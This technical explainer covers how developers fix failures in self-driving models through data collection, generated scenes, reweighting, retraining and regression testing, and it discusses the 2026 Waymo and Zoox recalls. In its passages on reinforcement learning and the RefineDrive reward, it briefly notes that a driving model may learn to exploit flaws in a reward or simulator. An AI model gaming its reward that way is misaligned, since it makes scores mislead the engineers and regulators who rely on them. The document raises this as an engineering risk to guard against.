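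The retrained detector reached an average precision of 12.0% on the new types of object without human labels, compared with 24.1% for a detector trained on full human labels. Average precision combines how many objects a detector finds with how often its detections are correct. After people labelled ten images during the checking step, AIDE's result rose to 14.2%, closing almost a fifth of the gap. AIDE's models can also hallucinate objects, so people still have to supervise the pipeline. Newer labelling models have probably narrowed the gap since 2024. A team can measure it on its own data by labelling a few hundred images both by hand and with the pipeline.

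The supplement to *AIDE* warns against simply adding a few human labels to a large auto-labelled set. With ten human-labelled images among 10,000 auto-labelled ones and 16 images in each training step, a human-labelled image would appear about once every 60 steps. Engineers have to sample the human-labelled images more often for them to have much effect.

### Four ways to get more examples

Once the labels are correct, engineers can search stored data for more examples, send a new trigger to the fleet, stage the scene or generate it. The table compares these options only roughly because costs vary widely between companies.

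| Source | Realism | Main cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored data | Real scenes, but only those that someone chose to save | Searching, checking and labelling | Hours to weeks |
| New trigger | Real scenes from current roads and sensors | Uploading, checking and labelling | Days to years, depending on rarity |
| Staged scene | Real sensors, but few locations and often dummies or actors | Test track, staff and props | Weeks |
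| Generated scene | Depends on the generator and on the examples it learned from | Building the generator; computation; checking | Hours to days once the generator works |

How engineers gather more examples often depends on how rare the event is. In the ranking example, pedestrians stepped out from behind vans 500 times per 100 million miles. A fleet driving 200 million miles a year would encounter this 1,000 times a year, and a trigger that catches 80% of the encounters would collect 1,000 clips in 15 months. The fleet would encounter only two fallen motorcyclists a year, so collecting 1,000 clips of them at the same catch rate would take more than 600 years. For a class that rare, engineers can search the archive for the few real cases but have to stage or generate the rest.

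Staging lets engineers control positions and speeds precisely and record a dangerous scene without endangering anyone. However, the model may learn to recognise the test track or the dummy instead of the danger. Engineers can reduce this risk by also recording the same track and props in scenes that need no reaction, such as a dummy standing still well away from the road. The other sources need contrasting examples too. If every new clip with a parked van also has a pedestrian behind it, the car may start braking for parked vans. Xiaomi's engineers included such contrasts in their roadworks and stationary-vehicle samples.

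### How much similar examples help

Singla, Chegini and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Centric Debugging*, tested the first option, searching a large pool for images similar to known failures. They collected photographs that a standard image classifier had misclassified, all from 160 difficult classes. They used 1,031 of these as seed images to guide the search and kept the other 719 as a held-out failure set, which played no part in choosing the new data. The pool contained 952,022 Flickr images with unreliable labels based on search terms.

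For each seed image, the software added 46 images from the pool that had the same label and similar embeddings. It first excluded images that looked too much like any test image, so that the new model couldn't succeed just by memorising near copies. Singla and colleagues then retrained the classifier with each of three sets of additional images.

| Images added | Number | Correct on held-out failures | Correct on ordinary test images of the 160 classes |
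|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 0% | 62.9% |
| Random choice from the pool | 47,426 | 20.17% | 63.9% |
| Whole pool | 952,022 | 23.09% | 49.2% |
| Images similar to the seed failures | 47,426 | 29.62% | 64.6% |

The targeted search worked best with a twentieth of the data. Adding the whole pool made the model much worse on ordinary images, probably because so many of the pool's labels were wrong. The held-out set contained only the original model's errors, so that model scored 0% on it. The new model corrected about 213 of these 719 failures but still got about 506 wrong. Adding randomly chosen images corrected about 145, so only about 68 of the corrections came from choosing similar images.

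Given this low ceiling, engineers can't assume that finding enough similar examples will eliminate a failure class. Some of the remaining errors may come from wrong labels in the pool, and others from classes that the network can't tell apart. Singla and colleagues also treated all the failures alike, without first diagnosing their causes. By contrast, Gupta and colleagues used named failure classes to decide where to collect data, and the simulated office robot's failure rate fell from 46% to 18%. The two experiments differ too much to show that diagnosis explains the better result, and a larger modern network might do better than the 2022 classifier. For a safety-critical class, a team should still expect some failures to remain and have another kind of repair ready.

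### Generated examples compared with real ones

Generated scenes are easy to produce in large numbers. *Object-Centric Data Synthesis for Category-level Object Detection* (2025) points out that they also come with precise labels, because the software sets each object's position. This saves labeling work only if the generator follows its instructions, because if it leaves out a requested pedestrian, the label marks empty road.

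For ordinary vehicles, recent generated images are a fairly good substitute for real ones. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) rebuilt recorded drives in a detailed simulation of the same streets, then used an image generator to make the simulator's pictures look like photographs. A detector trained on real images had an average precision of 37.6%. The same detector reached only 6.9% when trained on raw simulator images, but 33.9% when trained on the generated images, or 90% of the real-data result. Replacing half of the real images with generated ones reduced average precision by only 4%.

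Two other detectors scored slightly higher with generated images plus real images from other places than with real images from the target streets (51.0% against 48.8%, and 55.8% against 55.2%). But the image generator had learned from recordings of those streets, so developers might still need to record in a new city. The scores cover only cars, buses and trucks. As an example of a rare event, the paper shows a normally driving car that overtakes and stops, but it doesn't measure whether such scenes improve a detector.

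There is some evidence that generated examples help detectors recognize rare objects. *SynthDrive* (2025) added about 60,000 generated folding road signs and warning tripods to a driving dataset, which raised average precision on rare categories by 3.5%. *M4World* (2026) studied trucks carrying large trees, whose branches hide most of the truck from behind. Hundreds of thousands of hours of driving contained fewer than five clips of such trucks. The researchers adapted a video generator to those clips, mixing them equally with ordinary ones so that it wouldn't lose its general abilities. They then added 500 generated ten-second clips to 50,000 real ones. The detector's recall on the trucks rose from 1.0% to 69.7%, and its accuracy on ordinary objects stayed the same.

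The jump is too large to dismiss, but it is based on 99 labelled boxes. With so few real clips, those boxes can show only a handful of trucks, and the generator may have learned from some of the same ones. If so, the detector might recognise those trucks better than new ones. The experiment also had no comparison with an equal number of real clips, which would have been impossible to collect.

In *OpenLongTail*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) directly compared real and generated side-camera views as training data for driving decisions. They trained NVIDIA's Alpamayo R1 driving model on recordings of rare events, such as work zones and unusual vehicles, with either the real or the generated views, then tested it in closed-loop simulation.

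| Training data added | Average driving score | Events with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 random drives | 0.716 | 11.1% |
| Random drives and rare events with generated side views | 0.748 | 0% |
| Random drives and rare events with real side views | 0.764 | 0% |

Most of the improvement came from the random drives. The rare events added 0.048 with real side views and 0.032 with generated ones, so the generated views gave about two-thirds of the benefit. That estimate is uncertain because the test was small. Liu and colleagues mention 53 events, but the collision percentages fit a total of 17 or 18. If the total was 18, 11.1% means two collisions, and a model with none could still have a true collision rate of about 15%. The front view was real in every case, so the experiment supports generating missing camera angles, but not generating whole rare events.

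Adding rare events from Waymo's public dataset made driving at complex intersections worse. The score there fell from 0.747 to 0.699 with generated side views and from 0.743 to 0.691 with real ones, so generating the views probably did not cause the drop. Liu and colleagues suggest that the Waymo clips contained too few intersections with traffic cones or people directing traffic, which were common in the original data.

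None of these experiments measured failures on the road. The survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) cautions that improvements on generated scenes may not reduce real-world risk. It adds that the field lacks standard measures of how realistic generated rare events are or how many kinds they cover. The evidence so far is stronger for the appearance of rare objects than for the behaviour of people in rare situations, where a generated pedestrian may move in ways no real one would.

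Engineers should use generated scenes mainly for training and keep real ones for the held-out failure set. This is hard with only four real clips of a class, because a clip used to adapt the generator can no longer serve as an independent test. A team might use two clips for each purpose and add staged scenes to the test set, since these are at least recorded with real sensors and made without the generator.

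## Choosing the fix: retraining, rules or limits on operation

New training data helps only once a retrained model reaches the cars, which can take weeks or months. The cars keep driving in the meantime, and some failures don't come from the training data. Developers therefore choose among several kinds of fix and often apply two or three in turn. The times below are rough and assume the company can update its cars wirelessly.

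| Fix | Time to deploy | What it can reach | Likely side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow the operating domain | Hours | Every failure in the excluded conditions, whatever the cause | Lost trips and longer routes |
| Change the map | Hours to days | Known places only | Outdated entries keep cars off open roads |
| Add a rule or onboard check | Days to weeks | Any place where the car detects the rule's condition | Needless stops; conflicts with other rules |
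| Ask a remote human | Minutes, if staff are already on duty | Situations in which the car notices that it needs help | Cars waiting in traffic; staff workload |
| Fine-tune the model | Days to weeks | The failure class and similar scenes | Loss of older abilities |
| Retrain the model from the start | Weeks to months | Anything the model can learn | New errors anywhere |
| Replace hardware | Months to years | Things the old sensors or computers can't do | Cost; cars out of service; older data that no longer matches the sensors |

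Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model for a short time on selected data.

The diagnosis rules out some of these options. If neither the cameras nor the lidar can see through smoke, retraining won't enable the software to detect a fire engine behind it, though it can still teach the software to recognise smoke and keep away. Remote help doesn't prevent confident errors, because they don't trigger a request, and it requires enough staff to handle the requests that do come in. A fleet that drives 1,000,000 km a day and needs help once per 1,000 km generates 1,000 requests a day, or 50 hours of work at three minutes each.

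Limits on operation usually come first because they are quick to apply and don't require a diagnosis. Suppose a failure happens ten times a week, a limit would prevent 80% of cases from the first day, and a retrained model will take eight weeks. Over those eight weeks, the fleet would fail 80 times without the limit and 16 times with it.

### Three recalls from 2026

Robotaxi companies followed this order in three US recalls in 2026. In a software recall, the company itself writes the formal notice to NHTSA describing the safety defect and its remedy, and the cars don't have to go to a garage.

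NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 Waymo vehicles that might drive into floodwater on higher-speed roads. On April 20, an empty robotaxi reached an impassable flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected the water and slowed down, but kept driving. The flood swept the car away, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*. Waymo tightened its weather limits and changed its maps the same day. Retraining the perception system on more flood images might not have fixed the failure, because the car had detected the water and the fault was at least partly in its decision to continue.

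The limits did not solve the problem. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. Caution also caused problems in early May, when a Waymo in Austin blocked traffic at water that human drivers in the next lane crossed without trouble, according to witnesses cited by FOX 7 Austin. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the recall, and NHTSA told the company to describe one in an amended report. Seven months after the filing, no such report appears to be public.

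The second recall concerned freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 Waymo vehicles and describes 13 incidents and mentions others. In April, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures and response to them. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

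Waymo attributes the May incidents to software that put too much priority on avoiding other freeway hazards (a planning failure), failed to recognise the construction zone (a perception failure), or both. The software update addressed both failures and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Waymo also expanded what remote staff could do if a car entered one. The version of the report NHTSA received on June 17 only promised a remedy. The amended version of July 2 says Waymo began installing the software on June 16, resumed freeway driving from June 25 and had updated every driverless car by June 29.

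The repair did not solve the problem. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a new recall notice listing at least eight similar incidents between October 1 and November 6. On November 6, Waymo updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but a few days later three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways on November 11, and Waymo then suspended freeway trips in its other markets. The new recall, 26E086, covers 4,488 vehicles. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries but had no final fix as of November 30, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

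The June update may have reduced the failure rate but left too many failures for the regulator to accept. The eleven incidents in 40 days don't rule this out, because nobody has published how many freeway closures the cars met before and after the update, and Waymo expanded its California service area in August, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. The November 9 incidents also show the weakness of a partial limit. A car can avoid a closed lane in advance only if the company knows about the closure, whereas a ban on all freeways works without that knowledge. However, Engadget points out that the ban could change the cars' routes and make rides longer and more expensive.

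The smoke recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), was much smaller. It covers 105 robotaxis from Zoox, a company that builds its own driverless vehicles. On June 20, an empty Zoox robotaxi entered a fire scene that was hidden by heavy smoke and not marked with cones. It braked hard, steered away and stopped, and a remote operator then guided it back out. Remote help limited the consequences but came too late to keep the car out of the scene.

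Zoox decided on July 7 to issue a recall and strengthened its measures for keeping cars away from active fires. In the first version of its report, which NHTSA received on July 8, Zoox mentioned this interim step and promised new software. It released the software on July 15, 25 days after the event. Of the three recalls, this is the only one whose software remedy has not needed a follow-up recall. But Zoox found only one event of this kind, so even several months without another in a fleet of 105 cars would be weak evidence that the update works.

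### Giving a rare class more weight

A retrained model won't necessarily learn from the new examples if they are a tiny part of the data. Engineers can increase their influence by loss weighting, in which each example's loss ℓᵢ counts wᵢ times:

L = Σ wᵢℓᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Suppose a training set of 1,000,000 clips includes 100 of a fallen motorcyclist. If every clip has a weight of 1, these 100 clips make up 0.01% of the total weight. Raising the weight of each to 100 increases their share to about 1%, because their combined weight becomes 10,000 while the other clips still total 999,900.

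A share of that size can still change the car's behaviour a great deal. Suppose the motorcyclist looks like a low, dark shape from far away in 100 clips, and bags, shadows and scraps of tyre look exactly the same at that distance in another 9,900. An unweighted model gives such a shape a 1% probability of being a motorcyclist, which is correct for this data. If the motorcyclist clips have weight w, the probability becomes 100w / (100w + 9,900).

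| Weight on each motorcyclist clip | Share of total weight | Learned probability that the shape is a motorcyclist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 100 | 1% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 91% |

If the car brakes hard whenever this probability exceeds 30%, a weight of 100 makes it brake for all 10,000 shapes, of which 9,900 are harmless. If each shape also becomes clear a second later, while the car still has room to stop, braking early prevents no crashes and may cause rear-end collisions.

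One remedy is to give the harmless look-alikes extra weight as well. If all 10,000 clips have a weight of 10, the learned probability stays at 1%, but the group's share of the total weight rises from 1% to 9%. More of the training then goes toward telling harmless cases from dangerous ones as the car gets closer. The planner can use the accurate 1% to slow down gently. Scenario boosting focuses on the worst scenario, so it needs similar protection against needless braking.

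Oversampling achieves much the same by showing the rare clips more often instead of giving them more weight. The difference matters because networks learn from small batches. With batches of 100 clips and a weight of 100, a motorcyclist clip appears in about one batch in 100 and carries about half of that batch's weight, so training makes occasional large jumps. Showing each motorcyclist clip 100 times instead puts about one in every batch, which makes training steadier, but the model may memorise the 100 clips. Neither method adds information about motorcyclists beyond what those clips contain.

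### Keeping old abilities

Fine-tuning only on failures can make the model worse at what it already does well, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. All its abilities share the same parameters, and if the training data contains no ordinary driving, the loss doesn't penalise changes that make ordinary driving worse.

Even a little forgetting can outweigh a successful repair. In the ranking example, the cars met 500 pedestrians stepping out from behind vans per 100 million miles and failed five times. Suppose fine-tuning cuts this to one failure. If the cars also meet a million pedestrians at ordinary crossings over that distance, and their failure rate there rises by one in 100,000, the update causes ten new failures while preventing four. A rise that small is hard to detect, so a fix needs separate tests for side effects.

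The usual protection is replay, which mixes older data into training, as Xiaomi does in *DriveFoundry*. A random sample of old data is not enough. If a previously repaired class makes up 0.01% of the archive, a random sample of 10,000 clips will contain one example on average, and the old failure may return. Engineers can reserve a fixed share of the replay data for each repaired class and fill the rest with ordinary driving. More replay protects old abilities better but slows learning of the new class.

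Engineers can also freeze most of the network and train only a small added part. This limits damage to existing behavior and makes the change easy to undo, but the added part can't recover details that the frozen layers discard. Full retraining on old and new data together avoids the problems of training on them in sequence, but the new model may behave differently from the old one in any situation, so reviewers have more to check.

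### Why copying human driving teaches little about recovery

Many driving models learn by imitation, which means predicting what a human driver did next in a recording. Skilled drivers rarely drift towards the kerb, so the recordings contain few examples of steering back. When the model makes a small error, the car ends up in a position that is rare in the training data, where the model is more likely to make another error.

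Suppose a driving model makes ten decisions a second, and each has a 0.1% chance of taking the car off course. If the model always recovers at once, the car is off course for an average of 0.1 of the 100 decisions in a ten-second drive. If it never recovers, a mistake leaves the car off course for that decision and every later one. The average is then about ε × T² / 2, where ε is the chance of a mistake at each decision and T is the number of decisions. That is five decisions in this example, or 50 times as many. Without recovery, doubling the length of the drive almost quadruples the number of decisions for which the car is off course.

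Real models fall between the two extremes, but adding more good human driving mostly lowers ε and does little to teach recovery. A human recording of the scene where the model failed has the same limitation, because the human arrived there in a good position. Teaching recovery requires examples that start from the model's own mistakes.

One early approach was to create examples of unsafe situations artificially. The training data for ChauffeurNet, a 2018 driving network, included recorded human paths altered to produce such situations. Another approach is reinforcement learning in simulation, in which the model tries different actions, receives a score called a reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well. The model can practise recovering without endangering anyone, but it may also learn to exploit flaws in the reward or the simulator.

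### Learning from failed plans in RefineDrive

In *RefineDrive*, Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) combined corrections of a model's own failures with reinforcement learning. They first trained Qwen3.5-4B, a vision-language model with four billion parameters, to imitate human driving. The model takes the front camera image, the car's current state and its recent path, and outputs eight positions covering the next four seconds.

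Sun and colleagues ran this model on the training scenes of NAVSIM, a benchmark that simulates short plans in recorded driving scenes. They counted as failures all plans that caused an at-fault collision or left the drivable area. For each collision, they took the time, the type of object and its position in the camera image from the simulator's records, and they discarded collisions with objects they could not reliably locate in the image. For each road departure, they took the time and the side on which the car left. This diagnosis is more reliable than a language model's explanation because it comes directly from the simulated positions, but it identifies only the immediate event, not why the model chose the path.

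To replace each failed plan, Sun and colleagues searched a bank of human paths from other scenes. They started with the cluster most like the failed plan and stopped at the first cluster containing a path that met three conditions in the current scene: no at-fault collision, no road departure and a safe time to collision. From that cluster, they chose the qualifying path closest to the failed plan. They did not use the path that the human driver took in the same scene because it may differ from the failed plan in ways unrelated to the failure. For example, the human may have changed lanes when moving slightly to the left would have been enough. Some failures had no suitable path within the search limit and received no correction.

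This produced 32,650 training records. During fine-tuning, the model received the scene and its failed plan, and learned to write the diagnosis followed by the corrected path. It does this only in training. On the road, such a model would plan directly from the camera image, without the delay of a separate repair step.

Reinforcement learning followed. The model generated several plans for a scene, and training favoured those with above-average rewards. The reward was

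R = 2F + (1 − 0.5F) × S + 0.25 × F × P

F is 1 if the plan meets the three safety conditions and 0 if it doesn't. S ranges from 0 to 1 and rises with the safety margins and with how late any violation occurs. P measures progress along the route from 0 to 1. An unsafe plan scores at most 1 and a safe one scores between 2 and 2.75, so the model can't get a higher reward by violating a safety condition to drive faster. Because S still varies among unsafe plans, the model also learns that narrowly failing a safety condition is better than a severe collision.

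Sun and colleagues tested each version on separate NAVSIM scenes. Higher scores are better in every column, and the overall score combines safety, progress and comfort.

| Training after imitation | No at-fault collision | Stays on drivable area | Time to collision | Progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 81.1 | 87.7 |
| Human path from the same scene, with diagnosis | 98.6 | 96.1 | 95.7 | 81.6 | 88.2 |
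| Closest safe path, no diagnosis | 98.5 | 96.2 | 95.7 | 81.7 | 88.3 |
| Closest safe path, with diagnosis | 98.7 | 96.4 | 95.9 | 82.0 | 88.6 |
| Layered reward only, no corrections | 97.8 | 97.7 | 94.1 | 88.8 | 91.2 |
| Closest safe path without diagnosis, then layered reward | 98.2 | 97.8 | 95.3 | 87.5 | 91.3 |
| Human path, then layered reward | 98.1 | 97.7 | 94.7 | 89.0 | 91.6 |
| Closest safe path with diagnosis, then overall score as reward | 98.2 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 87.2 | 91.1 |
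| Full method | 98.7 | 98.2 | 95.9 | 87.2 | 91.7 |

The full method raised the overall score by 4.0 points, but the collision score rose by only 0.1. Most of the improvement came from staying on the road and making more progress. Reinforcement learning without the corrections already reached 91.2 overall, but that score hid a worse collision score than the original model's (97.8 against 98.6) and a worse time to collision. The corrections restored both but reduced progress somewhat.

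The layered reward also did better than using the overall score as the reward, with the same progress and higher scores on all three safety measures. The evidence for using the closest safe path instead of the human path is weaker. Before reinforcement learning, using the closest safe path raised the overall score by 0.4 points, even though the human paths scored slightly higher on average (95.8 against 95.4). After reinforcement learning, the overall gap was 0.1 points, with better safety but less progress. Sun and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so differences of a few tenths could be due to chance.

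RefineDrive had the highest overall score in its developers' comparison with other published models, ahead of DriveMA, which scored 91.2. ELF-VLA, an earlier method that learns from failures, had a better collision score, at 98.9. On a newer set of measures covering more driving rules, RefineDrive scored 89.4, slightly behind DriveFine at 89.7.

NAVSIM can't show whether any of this improves recovery over a longer drive. The model makes one plan from the recorded car's position, and the simulator carries it out for four seconds. Other road users keep to their recorded movements instead of reacting to the tested car. The model learns from mistakes in these single plans, but it never has to plan again from a position that its own error produced. Testing for the accumulation of errors that makes imitation fragile would require closed-loop simulation.

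The averages also don't show how many of the original failures the method repaired, because Sun and colleagues did not report results on a held-out failure set. The failure set contained only collisions and road departures. If the simulator's map still marks a closed freeway lane as drivable, a car that speeds between the cones without hitting anything passes all three safety conditions. The case would never enter the failure set, and reinforcement learning would reward the car's progress.

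## Reviewing a fix before and after release

Reviewers need separate evidence on whether a fix repaired the failure class, whether it made anything else worse, and whether both results hold on the road. A retrained model might detect every pedestrian behind a van in the test clips but start braking for shadows, and a model that avoids both mistakes in simulation might still fail when low sun shines into a real camera. Reviewers usually run the cheapest tests first and move to public roads only if the fix passes.

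| Test, in order | What it helps to establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out failure set | Whether the fix repaired the class | Rare classes supply few examples |
| Full regression suite | Whether anything else got worse | It covers only situations that someone has saved |
| Closed-loop simulation | Both of these, including how the car recovers from its own errors | The simulator may be unrealistic |
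| Shadow mode | Whether the new version makes sensible choices on live sensor data | The new version never controls the car |
| Staged release | Whether the results hold on the road in a small part of the fleet | Few cars meet few rare situations |
| Field monitoring | Whether they hold across the fleet and over time | Road users bear the risk of any remaining failures |

The regression suite contains the recorded and simulated cases that every new version has to run, including ordinary driving and all previously repaired classes.

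### The rule of three

Suppose a new version passes all n tests in a set. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. 300 tests without a failure support a failure rate below 1%, and about 30,000 support a rate below 1 in 10,000. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the team would need about 470 tests to support a rate below 1%.

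The meaning of the rate depends on how the team chose the tests. If the set contains only clips in which the old version failed, 300 passes are evidence that fewer than 1% of the old failures remain. But a fix can also cause new failures in encounters that the old version handled well, and this set doesn't test those. To estimate the failure rate per encounter, reviewers need encounters chosen without regard to how the old version performed.

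The rule also shows why road testing alone can't establish a very low fatality rate. *Simulator realism* (Urtasun, 2025) puts the rate for human drivers at roughly one death per 100 million miles, so supporting a lower rate would take 300 million miles without a death. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) similarly cites a need for hundreds of millions of kilometres. Waymo's fleet would need 18 months at 50 million miles a quarter, and any software change in that time could make some of the earlier miles less relevant.

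Near-duplicate clips aren't independent tests. Clips from one drive often show the same street, light and pedestrian, so a model that passes one will probably pass the others. Suppose a model passes all 300 clips in a test set, 30 from each of ten drives. If clips from the same drive always pass or fail together, the team has only ten independent tests, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 26% instead of 1%.

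Results from clips of the same drive are usually only partly correlated. A common estimate of the effective number of tests is n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of clips, m is the number of clips per drive and ρ is the correlation between their results. With m = 30 and ρ = 0.2, the 300 clips are equivalent to about 44 independent tests, which gives a bound of about 7%. Generating 300 weather variations of one recording creates the same problem. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (Huo, Wan and colleagues, 2026) accounted for this correlation by resampling whole scenes when calculating margins of error, because each scene had supplied two tests.

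### Leakage and repeated use of one test set

Leakage happens when information from the test set gets into training. For example, if engineers split a drive into frames and assign them at random to the training and test sets, the model is tested on frames almost identical to ones it trained on, and it can pass by memorizing the street. Leakage can also happen indirectly, when engineers adapt a scene generator to the test clips or use those clips to tune a braking threshold.

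The main remedy is to assign whole drives to training or testing before anyone cuts, edits or generates clips. *ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026), for instance, took its 5,120 evaluation samples from 448 driving logs that supplied no training samples, and also checked for overlap with the data used to train the original models. Separate drives can still pass the same roadworks an hour apart, so splitting by place and date gives more protection. Teams can also compare embeddings to find near copies, as Singla and colleagues did.

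A test set becomes less reliable each time a team uses it to choose between versions. Suppose a candidate must pass 300 tests without a failure to be released. One with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the team submits 20 such candidates whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. The real chance may be lower because the candidates are tested on the same clips and often share weaknesses. But engineers who see which clips failed can tailor the next candidate to them, which makes a misleading pass more likely.

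The test team can prevent this by keeping a final set sealed and using it once per release, while developers use another set as often as they like. If the team expects to allow 20 attempts on the final set, it can keep the overall chance of a lucky pass near 5% by requiring about 600 clean tests instead of 300. The team should also report only the overall result to developers and replace any clips it has revealed.

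### When a fix makes something else worse

Suppose reviewers compare two versions of the driving software and estimate the following failures per 10,000 scenes.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired class | 5 | 0.5 |
| All other situations | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 15 | 15.5 |

The fix removes 90% of the failures in its class, but the total number of failures still grows. Whether the new version is safer depends on how severe the failures are. The next table uses the severity scale from the ranking example, where an uncomfortable stop counts as 1 and a probable death as 1,000.

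| Severity in the repaired class | Severity elsewhere | Old total harm | New total harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15 | 15.5 | Slightly worse |
| 500 | 1 | 2,510 | 265 | Much better |
| 1 | 20 | 205 | 300.5 | Worse |

The fix removes 4.5 failures and adds five, so it reduces total harm if the removed failures are, on average, more than about 1.1 times as severe as the added ones. A small change in the severity scores can therefore reverse the result. Reviewers should also look at each new failure individually. If four of the five are uncomfortable stops but the fifth would probably kill someone, the five together add 1,004 points of harm, while removing 4.5 failures of severity 20 saves only 90.

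*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) calculates risk in a similar way, as crash probability times severity times exposure, summed over all scenarios in the operating domain. Exposure matters because difficult scenes usually make up a far larger share of a regression suite than of ordinary driving. Risk can also shift from one class of road user to another, such as from passengers to cyclists, without raising the total, so reviewers need limits for individual classes too.

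The measured increase might also be due to chance. Suppose the reviewers ran 10,000 scenes and, outside the repaired class, the new version failed 12 that the old one passed and passed seven that the old one failed. If the two versions were equally good, a result at least this bad for the new one would occur about 18% of the time. The same proportions in 100,000 scenes (120 against 70) would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

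### Why regressions are common

Older research on image classification shows that a model update can easily introduce errors on images the previous model classified correctly. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) called these errors negative flips in *Positive-Congruent Training*. They compared two copies of the same network, trained on the same images from different random starting points. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the test images. Replacing one with the other would therefore introduce errors on about 5.2% of the images and correct errors on about as many. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) found that retraining with additional data, the usual fix in an iterative data pipeline, also causes many negative flips.

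Reviewers can't reliably predict which correct outputs an update will break. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) reports on five language-model updates that raised average accuracy by between 4 and 20 percentage points. On one small programming test, each new version still failed between 10 and 17 tasks that its predecessor had solved. Low confidence was a useful warning sign on multiple-choice questions but a weaker one on harder mathematics and programming. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) points out that even confident, correct predictions can become wrong after an update.

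The whole regression suite has to run after each change. In ordinary software, engineers can often test only the parts that a change affects, but *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems* (2025) argues that this approach fails in autonomous systems.

The average score can also rise when more tests get worse than improve. Huo and colleagues tested a video model from Meta on 506 pairs of videos under four settings, asking it to identify the physically possible video in each pair. They then changed the scoring method but not the model. Accuracy rose from 48.5% to 51.1%, although 114 tests got worse and only 100 improved. The number of correct tests fell from 228 to 226, but accuracy rose because the calculation left out undecided tests and 28 fewer tests produced a clear verdict. Reviewers should therefore compare versions case by case, count undecided tests, and run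 both versions with the same test software.

Li and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on driving. They updated two trained planners on seven groups of scenarios from nuPlan, a public collection of real driving logs. They then ran open-loop tests, which compare a planned path with the human driver's recorded path, and closed-loop tests, which let the planner drive the simulated car. In 12 updates of one planner, the final version scored better than the original in six open-loop comparisons but worse in all 12 closed-loop ones.

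Comparing results on individual scenarios showed how much damage some updates had done. The other planner originally passed 48 of 56 closed-loop scenarios in the groups it would train on. After one update without replay, it failed 28 of those 48 and passed two new ones. With replay, it failed one of the 48 and passed two new ones. The scores from this small test couldn't show whether the version with replay was better than the original. On a larger set of 720 scenarios, that version scored slightly worse than the original.

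None of the 24 main updates measurably improved closed-loop driving, which shows that a good open-loop score is not enough to justify a release. Li and colleagues trained the planners on general groups of human driving, without targeting known failures, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a well-diagnosed fix causes regressions. The exact version intended for release also needs testing, because further training can undo earlier progress. In *MindDrive* (2025), extra rounds of training reduced a driving model's closed-loop success rate from 55.09% to 45.12%.

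A regression suite that resembles the training data will miss some of the abilities a model has lost. In *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a model adapted for driving that overlooked kerbs and rocks its general-purpose predecessor had recognised. To find such losses, they ranked about 200,000 scenes by how rare their contents were, checked the top candidates by hand and kept 1,000 as a test set.

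Reviewers also need safe scenes that resemble the dangerous ones. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) edits ordinary scenes to make them dangerous and keeps 559 of the originals as "benign twins". It uses the twins to check whether a planner trained on the dangerous scenes now brakes hard or makes less progress without reason. Training on the dangerous scenes cut the failure rate on dangerous test scenes to 34.0%, from 36.8% with training only on older data. The gain may be slightly overstated, since some test scenes were chosen because the comparison planner did badly in them.

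Developers can also reduce regressions during training. Yan and colleagues trained a new model to imitate the old one, with extra weight on images the old one had classified correctly. Negative flips, where the new model misclassifies an image the old one got right, fell from 6.44% of images to 2.35%, while the overall error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. A team developing self-driving cars would still need to check that the new model had not copied the failure it was meant to fix.

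### How far reviewers can trust a simulator

Lambertenghi and colleagues describe two ways an unrealistic simulator can mislead reviewers. It can give false confidence by failing to reproduce a real failure, or raise a false alarm by producing a failure that would not happen on the road. Of the 235 studies they reviewed on the gap between simulation and reality, only 61 reported measurements from more than one of four areas: sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle movement and safety outcomes. They caution that making a simulator more realistic in one respect does not show that its test verdicts match those from real-world tests.

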